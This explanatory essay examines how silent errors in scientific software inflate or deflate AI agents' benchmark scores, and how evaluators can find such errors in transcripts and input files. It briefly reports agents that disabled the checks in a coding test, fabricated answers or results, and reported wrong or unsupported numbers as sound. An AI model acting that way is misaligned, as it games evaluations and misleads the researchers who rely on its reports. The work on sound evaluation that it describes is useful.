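# How silent tool errors inflate or deflate measured AI scientific capability

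## What a capability score records and what a silent tool error is

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps, running programs and reading their output. Companies, universities and government institutes test agents on scientific tasks and usually report a capability score, which is the share of attempts that a grader marks correct. For scientific tasks, the grader is most often a short script that compares the agent's final number with a stored one, so the score measures how often the two numbers match. Readers generally want to know whether the agent can do the science. The score can mislead them because scientific software will often run to the end on wrong settings and print a believable result without an error message.

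Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including every tool call and intermediate result. Outcome-only grading is based on the final answer, without the rest of the transcript.

### From a question to a score

In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) give a battery research task to Paimon, a system of cooperating agents that they built. They ask it how fast lithium ions diffuse through a liquid electrolyte, the solution that carries charge between a battery's electrodes. They specify a lithium salt, its concentration, a solvent, room temperature and normal pressure, and ask for one number, the diffusion coefficient.

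The agent gets that number from a simulation package, a program that calculates how atoms move. The package calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom forward by a tiny interval of time, and repeats. Park and colleagues used LAMMPS, a popular simulation package. A person or an agent controls it through an input file, which is a list of commands. Most commands take input options, which are settings such as the temperature or the length of the time interval.

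The workflow is the chain of choices, commands and analyses that leads to the answer. In this task the agent packs about a thousand atoms into a simulated box and lets the box settle to its natural density. From a typical moment in that run, it starts a longer run at fixed volume, lasting about 1.1 nanoseconds of simulated time, or roughly a million steps. It then uses the recorded positions to compute the mean-squared displacement, the average squared distance of the ions from their starting points. According to the LAMMPS manual page *compute msd command*, the slope of this quantity against time is proportional to the diffusion coefficient. The agent fits a straight line to find the slope and divides it by six, the factor for three dimensions, to get the coefficient it reports. If the line fits badly, the agent is supposed to extend the run before reporting a result.

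A script then marks the number. *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 169 molecular simulation problems, uses a typical arrangement. The agent writes its values to a file, and the script passes each value that lies within a tolerance of 5% of the reference answer. The benchmark's builders got that answer by running the simulation themselves, using one particular workflow. The tolerance is needed because random seeds, numerical methods and even rounding on different machines all shift the result a little, so two correct runs rarely agree exactly. In one of their tests, Park and colleagues could require agreement to within 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ cm² per second only because they gave every agent that reached the last stage the same precomputed simulation output to analyse.

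### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park and colleagues sort the errors in such a workflow by how much damage they do and whether anybody would notice. Their clearest example is the simulation's time step, measured in femtoseconds (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). Suppose the instructions specify 2 femtoseconds. If an agent sets 1, the error is benign, because the simulation takes longer but the physics is still correct. If it sets 10, the error is loud, because the simulation crashes immediately. If it sets 3, the error is silent, because the simulation finishes and the output looks normal, but the thermodynamics are wrong.

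This is because the steps have to be short enough to follow the fastest motion in the liquid, the vibration of hydrogen atoms bonded to carbon, which repeats about every ten femtoseconds. Steps as long as the vibration throw the atoms apart. Steps of intermediate length follow it badly but don't produce a value that the program would reject. The three classes are therefore ranges on one continuous scale, as Park and colleagues point out, and the boundaries depend on the material and the stage of the work. Park and colleagues' own workflow uses 2-femtosecond steps in its first settling stage, where the agent temporarily gives hydrogen the mass of tritium, a heavy isotope that vibrates more slowly. The step drops to 1 femtosecond when hydrogen has its normal mass again.

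Misused analysis options are harder to spot. The LAMMPS command for mean-squared displacement has an option called "com", for centre of mass. When it is on, LAMMPS subtracts the shared drift of the selected atoms before measuring how far each one has moved. Drift of the whole liquid should be excluded, but in the lithium task the selected atoms are the lithium ions alone, so the option removes part of the motion that the user asked about. Park and colleagues found this mistake in every failed script from their simplest version of the agent. They suspect that the agent confused the option with a separate instruction to stop the whole system from drifting.

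If N ions wander independently, subtracting their average displacement lowers the mean-squared displacement by a fraction of about 1/N. With ten ions, the diffusion coefficient comes out about 10% too low, and a grader with a 5% tolerance fails it. With forty ions, the same mistake makes the coefficient about 2.5% too low, and statistical noise aside, it passes.

Whether an error is silent also depends on what the agent tells the user. In four of Park and colleagues' full runs, the straight-line fit fell just short of the required quality and the agent reported a diffusion coefficient anyway. In three of the reports, the agent noted that the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run, and the researchers classed those errors as benign. The fourth report had no such note, and they classed that error as silent.

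Human scientists have made errors of this kind for as long as they have had the software. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016), a review of mistakes in molecular simulation, warns that improper settings seldom crash a run but do yield unphysical results. In *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study of agents in astrophysics, agents that lacked context for the task failed mainly by silently computing wrong results. Some evidence suggests that silent errors make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. In the fluid-flow simulations of *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate scientific software, four recent models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had no trouble getting the solver to run. All eight of their failures came after it had started computing. The sample is small, but one would expect this pattern because a crash alerts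 the agent to a problem it can try to fix, while a silent error does not.

### Faults in the tool, and cheating

Some faults are in the tool, so the 2016 review's closing verdict, "It is always the user's fault," is too harsh for agents. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases and programs. They count an interaction as a silent failure when the call appears to succeed, the returned information is inadequate for the task, and the agent or user gets no proper notice of the problem. In their example, a database interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent writes about "the records" as if it had them all. A specialist who knew about the other 9,000 would reject the analysis, however careful the agent had been.

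Singh and colleagues confirmed 91 failures by hand. Of these, 52 were in the API (the interface through which programs query a database) and 25 were in the wrapper, the code that presents the API to the agent. In one case, the API for BiGG Models, a collection of metabolic models, returned an empty field for the organism even though the website displayed it. The test cases all started from suspected faults, so the figures show where such faults lie but are little evidence of how common they are. Agents seem poor at repairing these faults. In *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of production APIs, 94 runs ended on an empty result. The agent tried a different search value in 11 of them and recovered data in none, though it hedged most of its answers.

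Cheating is a separate problem. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written by Hamin and Edelman for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. Its examples include agents that looked up solutions on the internet and agents that disabled the checks in a coding test. An agent that sets a 3-femtosecond time step has attempted the task as set and got it wrong, without exploiting any such gap. Park and colleagues make the same distinction in their own system, where AI reviewers check each step and label an agent "Malicious" only if it recognises its failure and fabricates results to get past the checks.

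The distinction between cheating and a silent tool error matters mostly for choosing a remedy. Clearer rules and fewer loopholes reduce cheating, but they don't prevent errors caused by a misunderstood input option. Both can have the same effect on the score, since the grader may give full marks in either case for work that no specialist would accept.

### The four cases

A workflow is sound if a competent specialist would accept it as valid for the question and correctly carried out, even if it is not the usual one. Otherwise it is unsound. An outcome-only grader marks the answer and not the workflow, so each run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether its answer is marked correct and whether its workflow is sound.

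| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound workflow | Deserved pass | False fail (rate β among sound workflows) |
| Unsound workflow | False pass (rate α among unsound workflows) | Deserved fail |

The true rate, θ, is the share of all runs in the top row. The measured rate, p, is the share in the left-hand column, and it is the number a benchmark publishes. False passes raise p relative to θ, which is inflation, and false fails lower it, which is deflation. If the two are equally numerous, p equals θ even though the grader has misjudged many runs.

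Both kinds of error are realistic. The forty-ion run with the wrong option is a false pass. Possible false fails appear in Kumar and colleagues' check of their own benchmark, in which five human experts simulated 50 of the systems and 8 of their 95 values fell outside the 5% tolerance. Some of the eight may be experts' mistakes and some may be good work that the script would have failed, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

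Developers and governments use capability scores to help decide whether a model is capable enough in biology or chemistry to need stronger safeguards. False passes can lead them to restrict a model that cannot do the work, and false fails can lead them to release one that can.

### Why sound work is the target

The share of right answers on a benchmark doesn't fully measure capability, because a tester can count right answers only where a reference exists, and users also need right answers where none does. Kumar and colleagues compare a simulation to a laboratory experiment because nobody knows the density of a complicated polymer melt before running the simulation, whereas a programmer knows what a sorting function should return before writing it. Similarly, a chemist who gives an agent a new electrolyte has nothing to compare the answer with. The chemist's only reason to trust the answer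 is that the agent did the work properly, and a benchmark run that was right by luck is no evidence that it does.

*Position* (Eulig, 2026), a paper on AI agents in particle physics, describes a method that worked by luck and failed when conditions changed. Agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light at a detector in simulated ice. Three of the five agents that worked without hints computed the fraction of light arriving early in each event, but they defined "early" relative to that event's own duration. At 10 metres the measure separated the particles well, averaging 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. At 25 metres both averaged 0.51. The measure was tracking the amount of light, but the agents attributed the difference to a sharper leading edge in the electron signal, which their own data contradicted. Eulig found right-looking results with wrong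 reasoning in 7 of 28 runs. This is a small study of one physics problem, and it judges the agent's explanation as well as its method, which is stricter than checking only whether the method is sound. Even so, a grader that tested only at 10 metres would have had no reason to mark these agents down.

Recall can produce the same gap without any fault in the software. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 questions about single-cell biology datasets. Agents running on Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% with no data at all. Zhang and Li then removed or reversed the relevant evidence in the files and credited a correct answer only if the agent reacted to both changes. By that standard, accuracy fell to 41%. In one run, after they deleted the gene that was the correct answer, the agent reported that it was missing, chose it anyway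 as "the only option left", and still got full marks on the benchmark. The researchers describe this as a failure of construct validity, meaning that the score does not support the claims people base on it. Their measure does not penalise prior knowledge, which is not a fault in itself but will not help with a dataset whose answer nobody has published.

A more awkward objection is that somebody has to judge soundness, and may judge it poorly. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark of microscope-image analysis, scores both the process and the outcome of each run, and the two correlate only weakly (r = 0.29). When an expert cell biologist scored the process of 20 runs, the correlation with outcome was −0.03, though with so few runs that is compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction. Still, the expert gave process scores between 0.74 and 0.82 to five runs whose results were nearly worthless.

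Good process and correct results may be different things, or the scoring method may hide the errors that matter. A process score built from many rubric items can stay high when nearly every step is good and one is fatal. A 3-femtosecond time step, for example, spoils the lithium result however careful the rest of the work was. Soundness is therefore all or nothing, and an accurate estimate of θ depends on the inspector finding the one setting that invalidates the result. For a silent error, that usually means reading the input file.

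## Finding silent errors in an agent's use of scientific software

The input file is the right place to start looking for a silent error, but many runs go wrong later. An agent can set up a simulation correctly and then read the wrong number off the screen. To find a mistake like that, an evaluator has to follow the calculation from the first file to the reported answer, using saved copies of the transcript, input files, program logs and intermediate data. In *OSWorld-Science*, two agents failed a protein task although their reported numbers agreed with the reference. The fault was somewhere in the structure files they delivered, but evaluators can't identify it because the archive doesn't include those files.

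Reading the record in the order of the calculation makes sense because an early error spoils everything after it. Dividing the record into stages also saves time. Park and colleagues compared their multi-agent system, which works in small subtasks and reports after each one, with a single agent that did everything in one session. They found that the single agent's errors took more work to classify because the researchers had to read one long, continuous transcript.

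### Input files and options

An evaluator should check each command in the input file against the program's manual to see whether its options do what the task needs. Park and colleagues tested this stage separately by having agents write LAMMPS scripts for three tasks, usually 100 scripts per task for each version of the agent. The simplest version ran on GPT-5-mini and could search the official manual. On the lithium task, 1% of its scripts passed, and all the others had the "com" mistake described earlier.

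With the option on, LAMMPS measures each ion's displacement Δrᵢ relative to the average displacement of the lithium ions, Δr̄. Averaged over the ions, the result is

mean |Δrᵢ − Δr̄|² = mean |Δrᵢ|² − |Δr̄|²

The last term is the motion that the option removes. It is 1/N of the total if the ions move independently, and larger if they tend to move together. If they all moved in step, LAMMPS would report no diffusion.

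Park and colleagues then added a second model that marks the passages of each manual page that matter for the task, and the pass rate rose to 66%. This suggests that the agent mostly had trouble reading the manual. Software manuals are condensed and leave a lot for an experienced reader to fill in. But the second model was GPT-5, which is stronger than the GPT-5-mini that wrote the scripts, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5's own knowledge of LAMMPS.

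In the second task, on thermal conductivity, the agent's most common mistake was leaving out the "virial" option, which restricts the stress in the heat-flux formula to the part that comes from forces between atoms. LAMMPS accepts the command without it and computes a different quantity. The simplest agent passed 42% of the time, annotation raised this to 72%, and a critic raised it to 95%. The critic, two GPT-5 models that review the script before the job runs, caught the omission by comparing the script with the manual page.

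Omitted settings are hard to spot because the input file has no incorrect line to notice. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on nine models, using 94 tasks built from 15 published studies in materials science. One task asked for the input files for a quantum-mechanical calculation, in the program VASP, on two stacked sheets, each a few atoms thick. The sheets are held together by van der Waals attraction, a weak force between neutral atoms. Standard versions of the method largely miss this force, and VASP adds a correction for it only if the user requests one. Four agents, running on three of the models, left the correction out. VASP would normally run without it and produce a plausible structure with the wrong spacing between the sheets.

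The remedy is to record the value the program actually used for every important setting, including settings the agent never mentioned. Zhang and colleagues grade input files this way, counting a default as if the agent had chosen it.

Much of this reading can be automated once someone knows what to look for. Park and colleagues counted passes by having GPT-5 check each script against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the time step is 1 femtosecond. Three human experts separately examined 50 of the scripts, running each simulation without seeing the list, and their verdicts matched the model's on all 50. The list did not cover nine scripts for the third task, which used a command that changes the order of execution, so the researchers graded those by hand.

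### Warnings, ignored settings and convergence

The error with the "com" option left no signal in the output and could be found only by reading the script. Park and colleagues write that this is true of silent errors in general, but in several other cases the program printed evidence of the problem and the agent carried on.

One *OSWorld-Science* task asks how the brightness of an X-ray source changes over time, in counts per second. The detector is blind for a small part of each interval, so the agent must divide the counts by a corrected exposure time, which is slightly shorter than the interval. The agents on GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra both received a warning that suggested the option that corrects for this. The Luna agent switched to that option and printed the corrected exposures, but still divided by the full interval. Both agents reported rates about 1.3% too low. A third agent,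 on Claude Sonnet 5, scaled the background by hand after the program had already scaled it, so it effectively subtracted no background.

Evaluators should search the logs for warnings and check what the agent did after each one. They should also check that the program applied the settings in the input file, because a setting can be present and have no effect. In one task, an agent running Claude Opus 5 needed an add-on for QuPath, a program that analyses tissue images. The agent guessed which folder to copy the file into, and QuPath never loaded it. The add-on's menu entry was missing at step 19 and still missing at step 98. This failure was obvious because the run produced no result, but if a program skips a numerical setting, the output can look normal.

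Comparing the input file with the values that the program reports back can reveal a silent error. The GPT-6 Astra agent took this precaution when counting X-ray photons inside a circle. Before using any count, it read the circle's size back from the image viewer and confirmed that it matched the requested size.

Convergence records can also reveal silent errors, because many calculations improve an answer step by step or average over a long run, and the log records how far they got. One workflow in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark concerns magnetism in chromium nitride. The agent first has to build Wannier functions, which describe electrons as clouds concentrated around particular atoms, and then use them to compute how strongly neighbouring atoms couple magnetically. The program prints the spread of each cloud, which was 25 to 28 square ångströms in the passing runs. Of the 15 failing runs,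 nine used poor settings to build the Wannier functions, and either their spreads reached 105 to 215 square ångströms or the procedure did not converge. The resulting coupling strengths were off by up to 116%. In all nine runs, the anomaly was visible in the agent's own output, but the agent went on to the next stage without fixing it.

An experienced researcher would have stopped there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this kind of knowledge rarely appears in papers or manuals, so models have had little chance to learn it. This is speculation, but it would explain why agents that run the program fluently fail to notice a number several times too large.

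An agent may not follow even an explicit rule. In the lithium task, the rule was to extend the simulation if R², a measure of how well the straight line fits, fell below 0.97. The agent did so in three of Park and colleagues' runs, but not in the four runs with a poor fit described earlier, where it cited the user's request for a "quick" simulation. An evaluator who had seen only the three extended runs would have concluded that the agent handles convergence properly, so this check has to cover every run in the sample.

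### Hand-overs and units

Scientific workflows usually pass data from one program to another, and each program has its own conventions. In the lithium task, the agent has to pick the moment of the settling run when the density was closest to its average, and start the main simulation from there. An analysis agent reading the LAMMPS log guessed its layout incorrectly and selected the wrong moment without noticing. The main simulation then started from a box of the wrong volume, and nothing in that simulation's input file would show the error.

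Park and colleagues responded by requiring each agent to store its data with a description of what the data mean. The description can record, for example, whether the positions are "wrapped", meaning that an ion leaving one side of the box reappears at the other. An analysis that treats wrapped positions as real ones will badly underestimate how far ions travel. With this requirement in place, hand-over errors disappeared from the main simulation stage, and the pass rate among runs that reached the stage rose by 29.9%.

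The simplest test for an evaluator is to check whether both programs report the same value for a quantity such as the number of atoms, the number of saved frames or the volume of the box.

Units need a separate check because people tend to overlook them. In the photon-counting task from *OSWorld-Science*, the agent running on MiniMax M3 entered its circle's radius as 5 without the arcsecond mark, so the program used 5 pixels. The program's output showed that the circle covered 80 pixels, when it should have covered 326, but the agent still described the radius as 5 arcseconds. Its count of 1,394.34 photons was only about 2% below the reference of 1,424.92, because a quasar is nearly a point of light and even the small circle caught most of it.

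Unit errors are often easy to notice, since a factor of a thousand tends to give an absurd result. In one of Park and colleagues' runs, such an error produced a physically impossible diffusion coefficient. Unit errors are harder to notice when the quantity of interest barely depends on the setting with the wrong unit.

### The analysis step

A sound simulation can still give a wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the glass transition temperature, at which a liquid stiffens into a glass. Researchers find it by plotting density against temperature, fitting one straight line to the hot part and another to the cold part, and taking the temperature where the lines cross. The crossing point depends on the temperature range used for each fit, so the evaluator has to check both the simulation and how the agent chose those ranges.

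Tracing a reported number back to its exact source can also reveal silent errors. In the photon-counting task, the agent must report the number of photons left after subtracting the background. Unless the user marks the region around the source as background, the program lists the raw count, 1,427, under the heading "NET_COUNTS". The GPT-5.6 Luna agent copied that number. The GPT-5.6 Terra agent had marked the region correctly, but the row it needed was above the visible part of the window. It reported 1,410.72, which is the raw count minus the uncertainty of the background (16.28) rather than the background itself (about 2). It later opened its answer file, saw the same number there and described it as correct.

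Default settings cause errors at this stage too. Another task asks agents to interpret the nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum of a small organic molecule, in which each group of peaks belongs to particular hydrogen atoms. Five agents got as far as opening the spectrum, including those on Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. All five kept the program's automatic grouping, which merges two overlapping signals into one, even though the peak list on the same screen showed them separately.

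Agents often check their own work, but these checks can be weaker than they look. The Claude Fable 5.1 agent had to align a radar image with an optical one. It fitted a transformation to four pairs of matched points and reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels at those same points. At 104 independent points, the error was 216 pixels. A check can only reveal an error if it doesn't depend on the assumption that caused it, so the evaluator should ask where the comparison value came from.

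### How many complete runs contain a silent error

Park and colleagues made the best direct measurement. They ran the whole lithium workflow 60 times, and experts classified every error. Such samples are small because each simulation takes about twelve hours on a graphics processor.

| | No error | Benign error only | Silent error | Loud error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent system (30 runs) | 22 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
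| Single agent (30 runs) | 17 passed, with benign errors not counted separately | | 12 | 1 |

The single agent ran on GPT-5 in one session, with the same expert instructions and tools as the multi-agent system. Its silent-error rate was 40% (95% interval roughly 25% to 58%), against 13% (5% to 30%) for the multi-agent system. The difference is probably real, but Park and colleagues point out that they did not try to optimize the single agent, so the result doesn't show that several agents are generally better than one. For an evaluator, the more useful result is that 17 of the 60 runs were seriously wrong and 16 of those were silent, meaning that a check for only crashes and absurd values would have missed them.

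Another version of the test used precomputed output in place of the long simulations and checked the agent's work at five stages, with 300 runs for each of four designs. The share of runs that passed every stage rose from 29.7% for the simplest design to 74.7% for the most elaborate. Some failed runs still reported a coefficient near the reference, so a loose grader would have passed them.

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes eight longer workflows in which the agent runs every program itself. They classified 50 failed workflow runs by three models and found that 38 were scientific errors, meaning the agent made a wrong physical choice or carried out a correct one wrongly. Nearly all the rest hit the five-hour limit. For the other models, 22 of 52 failures were scientific errors and 26 were timeouts. Excluding timeouts, scientific errors account for 38 of 39 failures in the first group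 and 22 of 26 in the second. Some of these errors left visible signs, as in the chromium nitride runs, but the programs had generally accepted the inputs.

Kumar and colleagues report a very different mix of errors. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Codex and two open-weight models in April and May 2026, and the best agents fully solved only 21% of the easy tasks. Syntax errors made up 37% of the errors in the Claude agent's failed runs and 50% in the Codex agent's. Among the open-weight models, 46% of Qwen3-Coder's errors were fabricated answers, and 82% of gpt-oss-20B's were giving up too early. In LAMMPS tasks, about three quarters of the two stronger agents' simulation errors were syntax-level. Most of these errors are loud, although the paper's main argument concerns silent ones.

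I think the two pictures are compatible.

The agents in the earlier study had a time limit of five minutes plus three times the length of the reference simulation, and many ran out of time on loud errors before they could make a silent one. The classification method also matters, because an AI judge sorted simulation errors into preset categories that mostly describe failures that stop a program, such as atoms lost from the box or files that don't match. Silent errors would appear as wrong answers that the agent delivered without any error or warning from the software. On the hard tasks, the Claude agent delivered an answer in 25% of runs and a correct one in 4%. Some of the wrong answers may have been guesses, so the gap is an upper limit on how many of them came from silent errors.

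### Errors that feedback removes

Agents are good at fixing mistakes that produce an error message. On the single tasks, the three models that Zhang and colleagues analysed most closely made 18 errors in using software, all in tasks where the agent wrote input files without running the program. In the workflows, where the agent could run everything, these three models made no such errors and the other six made three.

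On six of the single tasks, several agents wrote the same wrong input. Running the program would probably expose some of these mistakes and leave others hidden:

| What the agents wrote | What the task needed | Agents (of four) | Likely result of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two element names for the force between two sheets (LAMMPS) | Six names, one per atom type | 4 | Error message |
| File names ending in "up" and "dn" for the two electron spins | The names VASP uses, ending in "1" and "2" | 3 | Error message about a missing file |
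| No van der Waals correction (VASP) | Correction switched on | 4 | Normal output, wrong spacing |
| No correction for uneven electron density around atoms (VASP, two tasks) | Correction switched on for metals such as vanadium and chromium | 2 | Normal output, less accurate energies |
| No separate categories for chromium atoms (VAMPIRE, which simulates magnets) | One category for each magnetic sublattice | 3 | Normal output, wrong magnetic structure |

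The manual misled agents into the first mistake. Its example has two atom types and two names, and the manual gives no rule for other cases. In 15 repeated runs on three models, every agent copied the pattern. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that an input is right, even when they run on models from different companies.

The errors that survive feedback are mostly unsuitable defaults, options that the agent misread, and data that one program passes to another under a wrong assumption. In each case the program receives a valid instruction and cannot detect that the user wanted something else. An automatic syntax check ensured that every script Park and colleagues' agents submitted was syntactically correct, so the remaining errors were either silent or appeared only during the run. Their third task, which simulates copper atoms landing on a surface, mostly failed with visible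 errors. The manual states a restriction on the landing region on a different page from its description of regions, and agents that missed the restriction got a crash, which is recoverable.

A benchmark that grades input files without running them will count some mistakes that an agent would fix in practice. Letting the agent run the software will reduce the number of failures, but a larger share of those that remain will be hard to detect.

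### Whether stronger models will solve the problem

These mistakes may be limited to weak models. Park and colleagues' error rates come mainly from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, which, like the models in Kumar and colleagues' study, are well behind the best ones available in late 2026. Newer models do much better on comparable work. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92 of the 94 single tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each passed all 24 of their workflow runs when the instructions described the method in full.

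The objection is partly right, and applying a 40% silent-error rate to a current model probably overstates the problem. But the perfect scores depend on the guidance. When Zhang and colleagues removed explanations of the method from the instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 21 of 24 runs, and all six failures were scientific errors. The samples are small, with eight workflows run three times each. Still, real research questions seldom come with a full description of the method, and the astrophysics agents in *Plausible but Wrong* also failed mainly when they lacked context.

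Longer workflows are also more likely to fail, because a run succeeds only if every stage does. Its success rate is the product of the rates for each stage. With more reasoning effort, Park and colleagues' best design passed 90% of runs on a five-stage workflow. If each stage stayed equally reliable, a workflow four times as long would succeed about 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. Better models raise the rate per stage, but people will also give them longer tasks.

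The perfect scores may also hide silent errors. In the workflows, Zhang and colleagues grade only the final quantities, usually with a tolerance of 10%, and they classify errors only in failed runs. With that tolerance, a run would still pass if a silent error moved its answer by 5%. The score of 24 out of 24 therefore shows that the answers were close to the reference, but not how many of the workflows were sound. An expert could check, because the published data include the records of every run, whether it passed or failed.

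## When a wrong workflow is marked correct

An unsound workflow passes whenever its final answer is close enough to the reference. The tolerance may be wide enough to cover the error, or the error may barely affect the graded quantity. The reference may contain the same error. The agent may also have remembered or made up the answer, or needed only one success in many attempts. It helps to know which cause applies, because fixing one, for example by tightening the tolerance, can leave the others in place.

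### Wide tolerances

In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents try to reproduce results from astrophysics papers, and the papers' authors set tolerances to allow for differences between correct implementations. But an unsound workflow is also marked correct if its result falls within the tolerance.

How many of them pass depends on how far wrong answers usually fall from the reference. A convenient measure of the error is the natural logarithm of the agent's answer divided by the reference. An answer that is twice too large then has an error of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that is half the right size has an error of −0.69. Suppose these errors follow a normal distribution with mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ, and the grader accepts anything between −t and t. The chance that a wrong answer passes is

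Φ((t − μ)/σ) − Φ((−t − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula takes the share of errors below the upper limit and subtracts the share below the lower limit.

As an illustration, take μ = 0 and σ = 0.7, and let the grader accept answers within a factor of two. Then t is 0.69, and the chance is Φ(0.99) − Φ(−0.99), or about 0.68. So two thirds of the wrong answers would pass. Other values give very different results:

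| Tolerance | Errors centred on the reference, σ = 0.7 | Errors centred on twice the reference, σ = 0.7 | Errors centred on the reference, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Factor of two | 0.68 | 0.48 | over 0.99 |

Kumar and colleagues use the 5% tolerance. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) allows 20% in a task on diffusion in molten silica.

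The formula also shows that noise can push a wrong answer back within tolerance. The "com" mistake lowers the lithium coefficient by about 10% with ten ions and 2.5% with forty. If the calculation has a random spread of 2% and the tolerance is 5%, a ten-ion calculation with the mistake passes less than 1% of the time, and a forty-ion one passes about 90% of the time. If the spread is 10%, the ten-ion calculation passes more than 20% of the time.

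Real errors come from a mix of faults, each with its own μ and σ, so the false-pass rate α is an average over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs. Errors from two faults can also cancel, as they often do in quantum chemistry. And agents tend to notice and fix absurd values, so the wrong answers that remain are probably closer to the reference than random mistakes would be.

Park and colleagues measured near misses of this kind in the version of the lithium task that uses precomputed output and requires an almost exact match. Of the runs that reached the last stage, 17.8% failed but reported a coefficient within a factor of two of the reference. When they added the critic, that share fell to 7.5% and the pass rate at that stage rose by 14.8%. If the 14.8% means percentage points, about 70% of the improvement came from having fewer near misses.

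The 17.8% isn't directly comparable to the 0.68 in the illustration, because the 17.8% is a share of all runs that reached the stage and the 0.68 is a share of wrong answers only. A few of the near misses may have been defensible. For example, an agent that fitted its straight line over a slightly different time range would probably have failed the exact match, though a specialist might accept that range. Still, a grader that allowed a factor of two would have passed all the near misses without its users having any way to know.

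Multiple-choice questions work like a wide tolerance. An agent whose simulation gives 4.1 can still pick the correct answer, 4.5, if the other options are 9 and 20. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) looked for such cases by rerunning 11,007 simulator calls from agents' logs and checking whether the correct value had appeared. It classes a right answer as "unsupported" if the agent never saw that value, whether the agent guessed or picked the nearest option.

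### Faults that barely affect the graded quantity

A tight tolerance is little help if the answer hardly depends on the faulty step. The quasar count made with a circle sized in the wrong units was 2% low, so a grader with a 5% tolerance would pass it. The same mistake would miss much of the light from a spread-out galaxy.

The score for one task in *Plausible but Wrong* did not cover the quantity the agent got wrong. The agent had to fit a catalogue of exploding stars and report the density of dark energy and the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. The way the stars' distances vary with redshift determines the dark-energy density. The Hubble constant affects the overall scale of the distances, but so does the stars' true brightness, and the data can't separate the two without an independent measurement of distance. A careful analyst would point this out.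 Instead, the agent assumed that the Hubble constant was between 50 and 90, got back a distribution that reflected only this assumption, and reported it as a measurement.

Four of the five trials finished, and none of the four reports mentioned the problem. Their average dark-energy density was 0.722, against a published value of 0.720 ± 0.020. The score falls in proportion to the distance from the published value and reaches zero at three standard deviations, so the agent scored 0.97. The score did not include the Hubble constant. The researchers found the fault because they also checked whether the results were physically plausible.

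Averaging can hide a fault in a similar way. In the same study's simpler tasks, agents run CAMB, a program that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. The grader scores how accurately the agent set each input parameter, of which there are at most ten, and takes a weighted average. A run counts as correct if this average and a separate score for the output are both at least 0.5. In a task with all ten parameters, an agent that left out the mass of the neutrino would lose only about 6% of the input score. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of eight tasks in gravitational-wave astronomy, used diagnostic scripts to check the agents' saved files and found faults in the physics, the method or the verification even when an agent's model ran successfully.

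*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) gives the full results of the muon and electron study discussed earlier, which used Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. Eulig looked for runs in which the result held up when recomputed from the agent's own data, but the agent's explanation contradicted those data or didn't apply as widely as the agent claimed. This was true of 4 of the 20 runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of the 8 runs on two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference abstract gives the Gemini figure as 4 of 8. The full paper counts one of the Gemini runs as an ordinary failure, because the agent claimed almost complete separation of the particles at 10 metres and the recomputed separation was close to chance.

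Three of the Claude cases involved the "early light" measure that worked at 10 metres and failed at 25. At 10 metres, a typical electron event in the simulation produced 114 detected photons and a typical muon event 14. With so many photons in electron events, a few are likely to arrive very late, which stretches the event's total duration so that most of the light falls in the first quarter. At 25 metres both particles produced about four photons, so the difference disappeared. When Eulig measured the share of light arriving within one nanosecond of the first photon, it was larger for muons at 10 metres (0.37 against 0.17 for electrons), the opposite of what the agents had concluded.

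The instructions made a difference, but not consistently. The pattern appeared in three of five Claude runs with open-ended instructions and in none of five with a step-by-step procedure that required tests at 10, 20 and 25 metres. Both Gemini runs with the same procedure showed it. In another condition, Eulig planted a false hint about the physics. All five Claude agents rejected it after looking at the data, but one then defended its own choice of measure by saying that muon light naturally spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7.

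Eulig proposes testing the agent's explanation under a condition that the agent didn't use to support it. This exposed four of the seven cases, and recomputing the early light with a sound measure exposed the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their success rate is less impressive than it looks. One person did all the classifying, and the models are now old. The study is good evidence that this kind of false pass exists, but it isn't good evidence of how common it is.

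### A reference with the same fault

The reference answer may itself be wrong. If it and the agent's answer come from the same program with the same unsuitable default, they share the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. In the formula, μ becomes zero and σ shrinks to the noise between runs, so even a strict grader will pass nearly every run that has the error. It will also fail an agent that chose the right setting, if that setting changes the answer enough.

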